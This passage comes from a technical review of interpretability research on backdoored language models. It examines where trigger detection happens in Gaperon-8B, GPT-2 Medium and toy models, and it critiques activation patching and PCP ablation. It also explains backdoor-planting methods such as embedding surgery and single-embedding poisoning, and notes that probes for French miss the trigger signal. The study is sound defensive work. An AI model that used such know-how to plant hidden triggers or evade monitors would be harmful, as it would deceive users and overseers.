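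Another test blocked the heads from reading the trigger positions. When the block started at layer 0, the preference for French never appeared, no matter how many more layers were blocked. Blocking only the last layers had no effect, but extending the block backward gradually weakened the preference until the block reached layer 17. This suggests that the model still uses the trigger positions well after layer 7, where Kulumba and colleagues say the gathering ends. Restoring the output of layer 17's attention gave a recovery of 22 percent, which varied widely between prompts. They could not determine what layer 17's attention does.

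Restoring the output of any single MLP in layers 5 to 30, at the last position, moved the model's output away from French, with recoveries between −5 and −20 percent. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the restored MLP output and the residual stream it enters, which otherwise reflects noise, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

The signal is nevertheless present at every layer tested. At each one, replacing the triggered run's residual stream at the last position with the baseline's removed the preference for French. The reduction was about 95 percent with English words as the baseline. With noise it was more than 100 percent, because the noisy stream pushed the output further from French than the baseline run itself did. No other position carries enough of the signal to make up for the loss. The replacement can also make the model's output incoherent, so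 it is not a usable way to disarm the backdoor.

Simple classifiers that tell French from English text by the residual stream missed this signal. They labeled the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though French was about to follow, so a monitor looking for signs of French in those layers would miss the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction separate from the one that represents ordinary French. This conclusion is partly uncertain because they found no stable French-English direction after layer 5 to compare the signal with.

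The recoveries from restoring individual modules are not shares of a whole, although Kulumba and colleagues treat them that way. They add the 62 percent recovered by the last MLP, which turns the signal into French, to the 22 percent from layer 17's attention, and assign the remaining 16 percent to smaller contributions and interactions. But the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each have a recovery of −5 percent or lower, which totals −130 percent or lower. The last MLP is the strongest module to restore on its own, but this does not mean that it accounts for 62 percent of the effect.

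### How noise hides early detection

Gaussian noise is a standard baseline, but it can disrupt far more than the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues inspected ten outputs from noisy runs, six were broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with random common English words like "the" and "of". The two baselines agreed to within about 3 percentage points for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP. At layer 3, however, recovery was 1 percent with noise and 47 percent with English words.

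Their explanation is that restoring the last position leaves the other eight trigger positions as they are in the baseline. If those positions contain noise, the heads in layers 4 to 7 read it and can no longer complete the trigger signal. If they contain ordinary words, the heads work more or less normally and the restored part of the signal remains.

In their review of earlier work, however, Kulumba and colleagues write that noise *inflates* early-layer recovery. Their own figures show the opposite, and an appendix describes the difference correctly. The mistake seems to come from their argument, made before presenting the results, that noise would widen the gap between the triggered and baseline runs and so raise the percentages. The gap was narrower with noise (6.4, against 7.9 with English words), and a wider gap would lower the percentage for a given gain, because the gain is divided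 by the gap.

They cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which did find higher values with noise, though in a different task. Zhang and Nanda had GPT-2 XL complete facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and compared noise with swapping in another landmark. When they restored five neighboring MLPs at a time, peak recovery was generally two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic problems in another model, swapping gave the stronger peaks, so noise does not bias the results in a consistent direction.

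Another of their experiments gave a result much like the one at layer 3. In a name-completion task with GPT-2 Small, they restored the activations of a group of heads that signal to later heads which name to copy. This recovered the model's full preference for the correct name when the baseline swapped the names, but only about half of it when the baseline used noise, because the later heads no longer attended to the right place.

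The 47 percent at layer 3 probably overestimates how much of the trigger the model has recognized by then. The median LD was −2.4 with English words in place of the trigger and about −0.7 with nothing in its place. A word like "the" presumably makes an English continuation more likely. Restoring the last position removes the effect of the word just before the prediction, where it matters most. If that alone moved the LD from −2.4 to −0.7, recovery would be about 22 percent even if the model had not detected the trigger. The remaining 25 points or so would still be far more than the 1 percent measured with noise.

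A baseline closer to the trigger avoids this problem. Lasnier and colleagues created ten fake Latin triggers for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word. With these as the baseline, they found that the French trigger's representation forms at its last token within the first 7.5 to 12.5 percent of Gaperon-8B's depth (roughly layers 2 to 4). This is somewhat earlier than the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 that Kulumba and colleagues measured with noise. Kulumba and colleagues say that the position of the rise does not depend on the baseline, but a recovery of 47 percent at layer 3 is hard to reconcile with that.

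Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones, so that the baseline prompt is as natural as the original. They also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the answer, because a probability already close to zero in the baseline run can hardly fall further, which hides modules that work against the answer. For "albert and james", a suitable baseline would be another pair of names with the same number of tokens. Natural prompts do not remove every risk, because the patched run still mixes activations from two inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three common intervention methods also push activations outside their natural range, even though none of them adds random noise.

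### Attention or MLPs

The results for GPT-2 Medium and Gaperon-8B both indicate that detection happens early. In GPT-2 Medium, the modules whose removal weakened the backdoor most were in the first 6 of 24 layers (counted from 1). In Gaperon-8B, attention assembles the trigger by about layer 7 of 32 (counted from 0). The results differ on which MLPs matter, since Lamparth and Reuel point to early ones in GPT-2 Medium, while the decisive MLP in Gaperon-8B is the last one. The studies differ in many ways that could explain this.

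| | Toy models | GPT-2 Medium | Gaperon-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 338,000 parameters, 3 layers | 355 million parameters, 24 layers | 8 billion parameters, 32 layers |
| Trigger | One token, at the end of the input | Three words, before the payload text | Three words (nine tokens), at the end of the prompt |
| Payload | Negative words | Toxic text | French |
| Training stage | Further training on poisoned strings | Fine-tuning | Pre-training |
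| Metric | Share of negative words in the top ten | Average toxicity of generated text | Logit difference for the next token |
| Main test of single modules | Removing | Removing | Restoring |

The last row could explain much of the conflict. If an early MLP is necessary for recognizing the trigger but not sufficient, removing it will weaken the backdoor, while restoring it alone will do little. The early attention head in the "Nobel Peace" example is likewise necessary but not sufficient. Conversely, if attention gathers the trigger through many heads in several layers, removing one attention layer at a time may have little effect. The GPT-2 Medium figures are consistent with this, since removing attention at any single layer beyond layer 1 lowers the ASR by at most 0.06.

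Both sets of results could therefore come from the same kind of circuit, in which attention gathers the pieces of the trigger, early MLPs combine them and later modules produce the payload. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and MLPs divide the work this way when models reassemble split words.

The evidence against early MLPs in Gaperon-8B is also weaker than it looks. Kulumba and colleagues discuss only the MLPs from layer 5 on. Layer 17's attention had the second-largest recovery of any module, at 22 percent, so an MLP in layers 0 to 4 could have recovered up to that much. They restored the MLPs only at the last position, but "Nocturnus" and "Aurorum" end at earlier positions, where an MLP could detect each word before attention passes that information on. For every MLP except the last, they used only the noise baseline, which hid most of the early signal at layer 3. Antoun and colleagues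 later found features in the MLP outputs that respond reliably to the trigger, though disabling them rarely stops the switch to French.

Restoring tests also tend to single out late modules within Gaperon-8B. When Lasnier and colleagues restored single attention heads, those in layers 17, 27 and 30 had the strongest effects. Several of these heads also encode the output language in ordinary text, so they are probably part of the readout. These results do not contradict those of Kulumba and colleagues, who tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6.

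The difference in payload probably explains why one late MLP stands out in Gaperon-8B and none does in GPT-2 Medium. A change of language is visible in the next token, and a bilingual model already has the mechanisms for it. A toxic passage develops over many tokens and may draw on many modules. The metrics also contribute, since the logit difference favors modules that act directly on the next token, while toxicity averaged over a whole text does not.

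Trigger length can explain the results in the toy models, where attention has no separate trigger tokens to combine, but not in GPT-2 Medium, where there are tokens to combine. Model size seems unlikely to cause the split between attention and MLPs, because Busigin and Pinter found the same split in all twelve of their models.

The effect of the training stage is unknown. GPT-2 Medium's backdoor differs from Gaperon's in both training stage and payload, and Kulumba and colleagues caution that backdoors that come from fine-tuning, use single-token triggers or have harmful payloads may produce different circuits from those they found.

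Applying both tests to one model would settle most of this. In Gaperon-8B, one could replace each early MLP's output at all nine trigger positions with its output for a fake Latin trigger. If this weakened the switch to French, early MLPs would be part of the detection there too. If the switch persisted even when several of these MLPs were replaced together, attention would be detecting the trigger largely without them, and the difference from GPT-2 Medium would have to come from the backdoors or the models.

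## Replacing early MLPs with low-rank matrices

After removing modules, Lamparth and Reuel replaced them with much simpler substitutes, because removal alone doesn't show which part of a module's computation the backdoor depends on. If a crude substitute restores the payload, the backdoor can't depend on most of what the original module did. They call this method principal component projection (PCP) ablation and use it to check that they located the backdoor correctly.

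The check is useful because removing and restoring a component can give conflicting results, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model in which several components contribute to one decision, that neither result limits the other. The effect of copying in a component's value from another prompt depends on how far the two values differ, while the effect of removing the component depends on its value on the current prompt.

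### From module outputs to a small matrix

PCP ablation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the module's output $f(h)$ for each input $h$.
2. Subtract the average output from all of them.
3. Find the direction $a_1$ in which the centered outputs vary most, then the direction $a_2$, at right angles to it, in which they vary most after that, and so on. These principal components all have length 1.
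4. Keep the first $r$ directions and replace the module with

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i$$

Each term projects the input onto one direction and scales the result by a factor $\sigma_i$. The number of directions, $r$, is the rank of the replacement matrix.

The recorded outputs fix the directions, leaving only the scaling factors to adjust. In the toy models, Lamparth and Reuel used a search program to look for the factors that brought the share of negative words in the top ten closest to the original model's share. They kept the rank as low as they could and ran a new search for every replacement.

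Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and take one direction, $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $\sigma = 2$. For the input $h = (1, 1)$, the projection $a \cdot h$ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Multiplying it by $\sigma$ gives 2.8, and the output is 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24).

The network adds this output to the stream, which becomes (2.68, 3.24). The stream's component along $a$ has grown from 1.4 to 4.2, while its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 0.2. In general, if we ignore the normalization step before each module, the replacement multiplies the stream's component along $a_i$ by $1 + \sigma_i$ and changes nothing else. This erases the component when $\sigma_i = -1$ and reverses it when $\sigma_i < -1$.

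### What the formula assumes

A real MLP can detect one pattern and add an unrelated one to the residual stream. The substitute reads and writes along the same directions, so it can't turn a signal along one of them into output along another. The nonlinear step between a real MLP's two matrices also lets it respond to "albert" and "james" together but not to either name alone. The substitute is linear, so its response to two signals is always the sum of its responses to each.

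The formula also has no constant term. Lamparth and Reuel subtract the average output to find the directions but don't add it back, so an input with no component along those directions produces an output of zero. The formula applies the directions to the module's inputs, although they were computed from its outputs. The substitute can therefore pass on a trigger signal only if the input already contains that signal along the directions in which the output varies most.

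Successfully replacing an early MLP with a low-rank matrix is better evidence that the MLP amplifies the trigger signal than that it detects the trigger. If a linear substitute works, the embeddings or an earlier module has probably already distinguished the trigger from near misses, and the MLP only enlarges the difference. In the toy models, only the embeddings and the first attention layer come before the first MLP.

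### Restoring the backdoor in the toy models

Lamparth and Reuel used rank 1 for the model with two sentiments and rank 2 for the model with three. Each replacement cuts an MLP from 33,088 parameters to 65 at rank 1 or 130 at rank 2, and nearly all of these describe the directions. The table shows the share of negative words in the top ten for the three-sentiment model.

| Input | Nothing replaced | First MLP | Third MLP | First and third |
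|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive words | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Two negative words | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Two neutral words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, then negative | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Positive, then trigger | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Neutral, then trigger | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Model's validation loss | 5.50 | 6.21 | 5.50 | 5.79 |

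Removing either the first or the third MLP eliminated the payload, and replacing either with a low-rank matrix restores it almost exactly. Replacing the third MLP doesn't raise validation loss, whereas replacing the first raises it from 5.50 to 6.21. Lamparth and Reuel point out that no later module depends on the last MLP, so errors there can't spread. Because replacement restores the payload at both MLPs, its success isn't evidence for an early location over a late one.

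Replacing the first MLP in the two-sentiment model also raised the loss from 5.46 to 6.25, which the top-ten scores do not reflect. If each word is one token, a model that gave equal probability to the 250 words of the right sentiment would have a loss of 5.52, and one that gave equal probability to all 500 words would have a loss of 6.21. By loss, the edited model predicts the next word no better than a model that ignores sentiment, even though its top ten words have the right sentiment on the two-word test inputs. It may spread its probabilities badly, or it may fail on the longer strings in the validation set. The search aimed to match the top-ten scores and did not use the loss.

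Lamparth and Reuel then varied the scaling factor of the first MLP's replacement in the two-sentiment model. The table gives each setting as a multiple of the value the search found.

| Scaling factor | Negative share after a positive word and the trigger | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 5.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 6.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 6.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.42 | 6.28 |

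At a factor of 1.00, the replacement exactly matches the original model's share of 0.35, but this match was easy to get because the replacement has one adjustable number and only one score to match. The scores for the four kinds of input without the trigger stay at 0.00 or 1.00 at every setting in the table. The trigger score rises from 0.00 to 0.42 as the factor grows, so some factor in between was bound to give 0.35. The three-sentiment model similarly has two adjustable numbers and two trigger scores.

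The response's selectivity is harder to explain by tuning. At factors of 0.75 and above, the trigger produces negative words, while pairs of ordinary positive words produce none. One direction in the first MLP's input, together with the later modules, is therefore enough to separate "love" from other positive words.

In the three-sentiment model, Lamparth and Reuel also changed the behavior itself by multiplying one scaling factor by −1.2 and the other by 0.5. This raised the share of negative words after a positive word and the trigger to 0.41. After two negative words, where the original model always continues with negative words, the share fell to 0.08. The edited model therefore produced negative words almost exclusively after the trigger, unlike the original. Depending on the factors, the same two directions can produce the original behavior or a quite different one. Oddly, the loss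 was lower than for the faithful replacement, at 5.83 compared with 6.21.

### Replacing attention layers as a comparison

Lamparth and Reuel also replaced the second attention layer, and then the second and third together, with matrices of rank 4. They needed the higher rank because attention layer outputs are more varied.

| Model | Attention replaced | Negative share after a positive word and the trigger | Validation loss |
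|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentiments | None | 0.35 | 5.46 |
| Two sentiments | Layer 2 | 0.36 | 5.62 |
| Two sentiments | Layers 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 5.95 |
| Three sentiments | None | 0.23 | 5.50 |
| Three sentiments | Layer 2 | 0.24 | 5.51 |
| Three sentiments | Layers 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 5.57 |

These replacements work about as well as the MLP ones. Lamparth and Reuel say the replacements don't count as inserting the backdoor, because the removal tests had already shown that these layers aren't mainly responsible for it. That is reasonable, but it means that the evidence favoring the MLPs comes from the removals rather than the replacements.

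To test whether the backdoor depends on the attention layer as it does on the first MLP, the researchers also varied the attention layer's scaling factors. In the three-sentiment model, halving all four factors for layer 2 gave a share of 0.30, and raising them by half gave 0.26. In the two-sentiment model, cutting the first MLP's factor by only a quarter halved the response. This suggests that the backdoor depends more on the MLP, although the comparison is between different models and replacements of different rank. The increase to 0.30 is also consistent with the finding that removing the attention layer strengthened the payload.

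The attention replacements also show where the toy models combine the two words. The formula contains only the stream at one position, so a replaced attention layer can't move information between tokens. With the second and third attention layers replaced, only the first can carry information about the preceding word to the trigger's position. The preceding word then has less effect on the trigger's score, which is 0.30 after a positive word and 0.36 after a neutral one, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in the original model. The backdoor still works, so it doesn't need attention in the later layers to gather information about the trigger, as one would expect when the trigger is a single token.

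### Two MLPs in GPT-2 Medium

In GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 of 24 (counted from 1) with rank-2 matrices. They found the directions for these matrices using harmless texts, toxic texts and texts containing the trigger. This reduced each MLP from about 8.4 million parameters to 2,050. The two replacements have four scaling factors in total, and the researchers chose one set of values meant to restore the backdoor and another meant to suppress it.

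| Version of the model | ASR | ATR | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| MLPs removed | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| MLPs replaced, to restore | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| MLPs replaced, to suppress | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |

Removing the MLPs lowered the ASR by 0.17, and the restoring replacement recovered 0.07 of that, or 41 percent. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 47 percent. None of the factors that Lamparth and Reuel tried raised the ASR above 0.19.

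Replacing the early MLPs with low-rank matrices recovers part of the ASR lost by removing them, but the language modeling loss stays just as high. General damage to the model's language ability therefore can't explain the whole drop in ASR after removal.

A replacement that simply made the model more toxic would also raise the ASR. Adding 0.07 to the toxicity of every output would raise the ATR to about 0.08, but the ATR stays at 0.01, which rules out a uniform increase. A proportional increase is still possible, because it would raise the ATR from 0.01 to less than 0.02, a change that rounding could hide. The rise in ASR from 0.12 to 0.19 could also be noise, since it would be about 1.4 standard errors with the same hypothetical 100 prompts as for the single removals.

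The suppressing version lowers the ASR to 0.07, below the level reached by removing the MLPs. Failing to pass on the trigger signal can't by itself explain this difference. The replacement may counteract the trigger signal that other modules still provide, which it could do with negative factors. Alternatively, the removed MLPs' average outputs, which came partly from toxic texts, may have been adding some toxicity. In either case, the result shows that these layers are a convenient place to weaken the payload, but not that they detect the trigger.

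Lamparth and Reuel applied the same procedure to a clean GPT-2 Medium, without changing the trigger's embeddings. Average toxicity was then 0.03 with the trigger and 0.01 without it, compared with 0.00 in both cases for the original clean model. The four scaling factors therefore can't create a strong backdoor on their own, which makes it less likely that the tuning alone produced the 0.19 in the backdoored model. The result also counts against locating the whole backdoor in these two MLPs, because most of the response must depend on other things that the poisoned fine-tuning changed.

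Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a similar gap between repair and transfer in attention heads. In one language model with about 7 billion parameters, disabling a set of heads damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control activation from a subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the effect was not specific to addition. A component's activation can therefore repair a behavior in its original context without transferring that behavior to another context.

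### How much a tuned replacement can show

The search that sets the scaling factors targets the same scores that are later used as evidence of success. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines a closely related problem in activation patching, where researchers often train a method to find the direction in a model's state that carries some concept. On movie reviews, copying one such direction in a small language model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the network's actual effect. They found this just before the output in fourteen models.

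The search on the toy models also aimed to match the original scores, so there is no reason to suspect that it exaggerated the effect. But because it was designed to reach those scores, its success is less informative than the limit of 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium, where the search fell short. Either the backdoor uses more than two directions in each MLP, or it uses operations that a linear map can't reproduce.

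A replacement can also produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing activations along a few directions can alter a model's behavior through a dormant pathway, which plays no part in its ordinary computation. Other researchers dispute this reading of at least one of their cases. PCP ablation seems to carry the same risk. With a large enough factor, the substitute could send a stronger signal along $a_i$ than the original MLP ever does, and later modules might still turn it into toxic words.

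Lamparth and Reuel acknowledged part of this problem in an earlier version of their paper. They wrote that PCP ablation is not a true mechanistic interpretability tool, because it matches a module's outputs in simplified form without explaining how the module works. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the general problem to sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different steps.

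When the goal is to locate trigger detection, the more serious risk is that a replacement moves a computation to a different depth. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to replace a model's MLPs, matched the model's behavior but rewrote computations that took several steps through the layers as a sum of single steps. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders of this kind to follow the computation of an 18-layer language model. These transcoders are at least trained to approximate the MLPs they replace, whereas PCP's scaling factors are fitted only to the model's final output.

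Being able to strengthen or weaken a backdoor by changing a layer doesn't show that the backdoor is located there either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where activation patching located facts in language models with how well the facts could be edited at different layers. The success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where patching located the fact. Some layers were simply easier to edit than others. Layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium may also be easier to edit, since Lamparth and Reuel chose to replace them because removing them had weakened the backdoor.

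### Controls that would settle the question

Replacing $a_1$ and $a_2$ with random directions and repeating the search would test whether the principal directions matter. If the backdoor returned just as strongly, the tuning would be responsible. This is a real risk. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mentions earlier work in which a related technique, choosing which parts of a network to keep, performed well on vision tasks even when the network's weights were random. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) made a similar comparison between deleting a set of directions and deleting random sets of the same size. This reversed the original conclusion, because representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to carry most of the task.

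PCP ablation uses each direction twice, once to read and once to write. In GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions, a random direction therefore has, on average, about a thousandth of the effect along a given direction that the direction itself would have. If random directions were tested with the same range of scaling factors, they would fail for that reason alone, so the search should instead match the size of the replacement's output.

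Late layers need the same test as early ones. Lamparth and Reuel could have replaced the MLPs in layers 20 and 21, for example, and searched for factors that raise or lower the ASR. Removing single late MLPs had no significant effect, so there would be little to restore. But if tuning the replacements could still move the ASR by 0.05 to 0.07, the changes from layers 2 and 3 would not be evidence of anything specific to early layers. This control is more important because the third MLP was so easy to replace in the toy models.

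Testing the replacement on held-out inputs would show whether it reproduces a mechanism or only a set of scores. Lamparth and Reuel found the directions from the same test inputs on which they measured success, and describe no separate inputs for tuning. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced parentheses and code completion, simplified the models' internal representations, and tested the results on new kinds of input. The simplified versions matched the originals less well there than on familiar input. Some failed where the original succeeded, and others did the reverse.

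A better test would tune the scaling factors on one set of prompts and measure the ASR on another, including near misses such as "albert and thomas". It could also include a second backdoor with a different trigger. If factors tuned for the first backdoor also restored the second, the replacement would be amplifying toxicity or rare phrases in general. Ahmad and colleagues tested their straight-line fits in a similar way, fitting them at three doses and then predicting the response at two others, with a median error of 9 percent of each component's response range.

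Antoun and colleagues use a further check when testing the Gaperon backdoors. They replace a module's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned feature directions, and then disable some of those features. They count the result only if the model still switches language at least half the time before they disable any features, because below that rate the autoencoder itself might have broken the backdoor. The toy replacements roughly meet this standard, because Lamparth and Reuel first restored the original scores and then reduced the factor. The GPT-2 Medium replacement is harder to judge, since 0.12 of its 0.19 ASR would be present without any substitute.

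### Later use of the method

No later published study appears to have replicated PCP ablation or used it on another backdoor. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in models with a separate memory component, cites Lamparth and Reuel only as a precedent for working with small, controlled models.

The closest related work is *ProjLens* (2026), which studies backdoors in the projector, the part of a multimodal model that connects images to the language model. It subtracts the clean projector's weights from the backdoored ones and finds the main components of the difference. Subtracting the top few components from the backdoored weights is meant to remove the backdoor, and adding them to the clean weights is meant to recreate it. This requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender may not have, but the components and their sizes come directly from the weights, so they can't be tuned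 until the backdoor reappears. Comparing clean and backdoored GPT-2 Medium weights layer by layer in the same way would test the location Lamparth and Reuel propose without any tuned factors.

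## How much of the trigger the token embeddings carry

Lamparth and Reuel name the token embeddings alongside the early MLPs, and this part of their conclusion could mean three things. The first is that the embeddings contain the information that the trigger is present, which is true of every text trigger because the model receives only embeddings and their positions. The second is that the poisoned training changed the trigger's embeddings. Anyone with both versions of the model can check this by comparing their embedding tables. The third is that the backdoor depends on those changes, so restoring the old embeddings would weaken it. Only the third would tell us much about how the backdoor works.

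A change in the embedding table is weak evidence by itself. GPT-2 models use the same table to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, as *Copy Suppression* notes for GPT-2 Small. Fine-tuning on passages that contain "albert and james" therefore changes the entries for these words partly because the model is learning to predict them. The change would be informative only if it were larger than the change for other words inserted just as often without a payload.

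### The evidence from the toy model and GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel assume that fine-tuning changes the embeddings, but do not report by how much. They support the assumption with a plot from the toy model with three sentiments. They recorded the residual stream at the second word, just after the first MLP, and found the two directions that best spread out the pairs of positive, negative and neutral words. Each sentiment formed a cluster. When they added the inputs ending in "love" to the plot, these formed a separate cluster in the backdoored model, although "love" is a positive word, but not in the model without the backdoor.

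Part of this separation arises because every triggered input ends in the same word, whereas the positive pairs end in many different ones, so the triggered inputs would sit close together in any model. The comparison with the clean model is more informative, because it implies that the poisoned training moved "love" away from the other positive words. But by that point the stream combines the token embeddings with the outputs of the first attention layer and the first MLP, and a change in any of the three could have moved the cluster. Plotting the embeddings before the first layer would have shown whether "love" was already separate from the other positive words.

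The other evidence comes from editing a clean GPT-2 Medium. Lamparth and Reuel first replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 (of 24, counted from 1) with low-rank matrices, which gave an ASR of 0.03. They then overwrote a random 40 percent of the numbers in the trigger tokens' embeddings with the corresponding numbers in a common curse word's embedding. The ASR rose to 0.06, while the ATR stayed at 0.01 and the validation loss at 3.44.

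An increase of 0.03 is weak evidence, because it would be about one standard error with the hypothetical 100 prompts from the earlier estimates. Even if the increase is real, 0.06 is only about a fifth of the 0.29 that poisoned fine-tuning produced, so the edits reproduce little of the actual backdoor.

The result could also arise without a backdoor mechanism, because any language model is more likely to produce a toxic continuation when the prompt contains something close to a curse word. Making the same edit without replacing the MLPs would test this, but Lamparth and Reuel report no such run. If the ASR also rose by 0.03 in that test, the embeddings and the MLPs would be contributing separately, and the reported result would not support a mechanism that combines them.

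The edit also doesn't test the strongest claim, that the trained backdoor depends on the altered embeddings. Changing a clean model's embeddings can show only that the altered embeddings are able to produce some toxicity. A test of dependence would restore the original embeddings for "albert", "and" and "james" in the backdoored GPT-2 Medium and measure the ASR again.

### When one embedding is enough

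The idea of editing a trigger's embedding comes from earlier work on BERT, a model that developers usually fine-tune to classify text. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave rare trigger words an embedding typical of words that already suggest the attacker's chosen class, which they called embedding surgery. They then fine-tuned the model on clean movie reviews, as an unsuspecting user might, with settings that tend to erase backdoors. The trigger still flipped 30 to 39 percent of the labels, compared with 6 percent in a model that nobody had tampered with.

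The full method, which also trained the rest of the model, flipped 50 to 63 percent. Without the embedding edit, the same training flipped 51 percent when the attacker had the user's own data, but only 10 to 30 percent when the attacker had only similar data. With similar data, the embedding edit alone did slightly to considerably better than training the whole model without it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, obtained a much stronger result by optimizing the embedding of a single rare word and leaving a BERT classifier's other parameters unchanged. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of texts from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. The ASR was between 99 and 100 percent on three sets of reviews when they optimized the embedding on matching data. It fell to 73 percent in one case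 where they optimized on short sentences and tested on longer reviews. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed, because text without the trigger word goes through the same model as before.

This attack alters only the trigger's entry in the embedding table and leaves the layers unchanged, so looking for a learned trigger detector among the MLPs would be pointless. The altered vector affects those layers much as an extremely positive or negative word would.

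Yang and colleagues' result shows that changed embeddings can be enough for a backdoor, but under favorable conditions. The trigger is one rare token, so nothing else in the text depends on its embedding, and the payload is a choice between a few labels. "Albert and james" is a harder case because "and" occurs in almost every paragraph, so a large change to its embedding would also affect ordinary text.

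A backdoor can be put in the embeddings, but ordinary poisoned training may put it elsewhere. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) tests this on a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison, by swapping the embeddings between a backdoored copy and a clean one. Triggered sentences gave nearly the same vectors as in the clean model when only the embeddings were backdoored, and vectors like those of the fully backdoored model when only the layers were. The changed embeddings were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the backdoor to work. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can hide small effects, and the swap treats all the layers as one block, so it doesn't show whether early or late layers matter.

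*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports a similar result for a very common word. In one BERT model, "the" works as a trigger, but only when the text contains it often enough. The embedding of "the" is identical at each occurrence, so the model must be combining information from several positions to detect the trigger. In the same study, triggers split into two to nine tokens worked about as well as a one-token trigger, with no clear decline as they got longer.

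Backdoors also work when trained through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weight matrices. LoRA training normally leaves the embedding table frozen, so these backdoors usually can't depend on changed embeddings.

### A trigger that depends on token order

The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B is the clearest case of a trigger that no single embedding can carry. When Kulumba and colleagues put its nine tokens in random order, the model still received the same embeddings but rarely preferred French. The median logit difference fell to −0.5, close to its value with no trigger.

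They then kept each word intact and rearranged only the three words. With A, B and C standing for the words in their original order, the trigger worked at these rates:

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The model is thus sensitive to the order of tokens within each word but largely unaffected by the order of the words. Kulumba and colleagues infer that attention heads first assemble each word from its three tokens and then add the results at the last position, where the order of addition doesn't matter. That would explain most of the table, but not the drop for the full reversal. They suggest that the reversal puts the words at positions that later heads aren't tuned to. It is also the only arrangement in which no pair of words keeps its original order, so the model may need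 at least one pair in the right order.

The random shuffle also moved tokens across word boundaries, so it doesn't show how much disorder the model tolerates. Swapping two tokens inside one word, with the other two words intact, would be a finer test. Leaving out a whole word would test whether the model needs all three, as the adding-up account assumes.

The embeddings of the shuffled Latin tokens have a misleading resemblance to French, which does not produce the switch. At the first layer, classifiers trained to tell French from English rated these tokens about 50 percent likely to be French, and as high as 90 percent on some prompts. By layer 4 (of 32, counted from 0), the rating had fallen below 10 percent.

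Pre-training could still have adjusted the nine embeddings to make the trigger easier to assemble, but this evidence rules out a backdoor like Yang and colleagues', in which one altered vector alone produces the backdoor behavior.

### How early layers build words and phrases

Models have to assemble tokens into larger units all the time, and the attention layers are partly specialized for it from the start. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* demonstrates this for the first attention layer of GPT-2 from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Part of the score that determines how much token *i* attends to an earlier token *j* depends only on which two tokens they are:

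$$\frac{e_i\, W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two embeddings, $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix from one attention head, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ rescale the inputs to a standard size. In one head, versions of "Liber" score highest for "tarian". In another, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" score highest for "Jackson", so the preference extends to names made of two whole words. A separate part of the score depends on the position vectors and favors nearby tokens.

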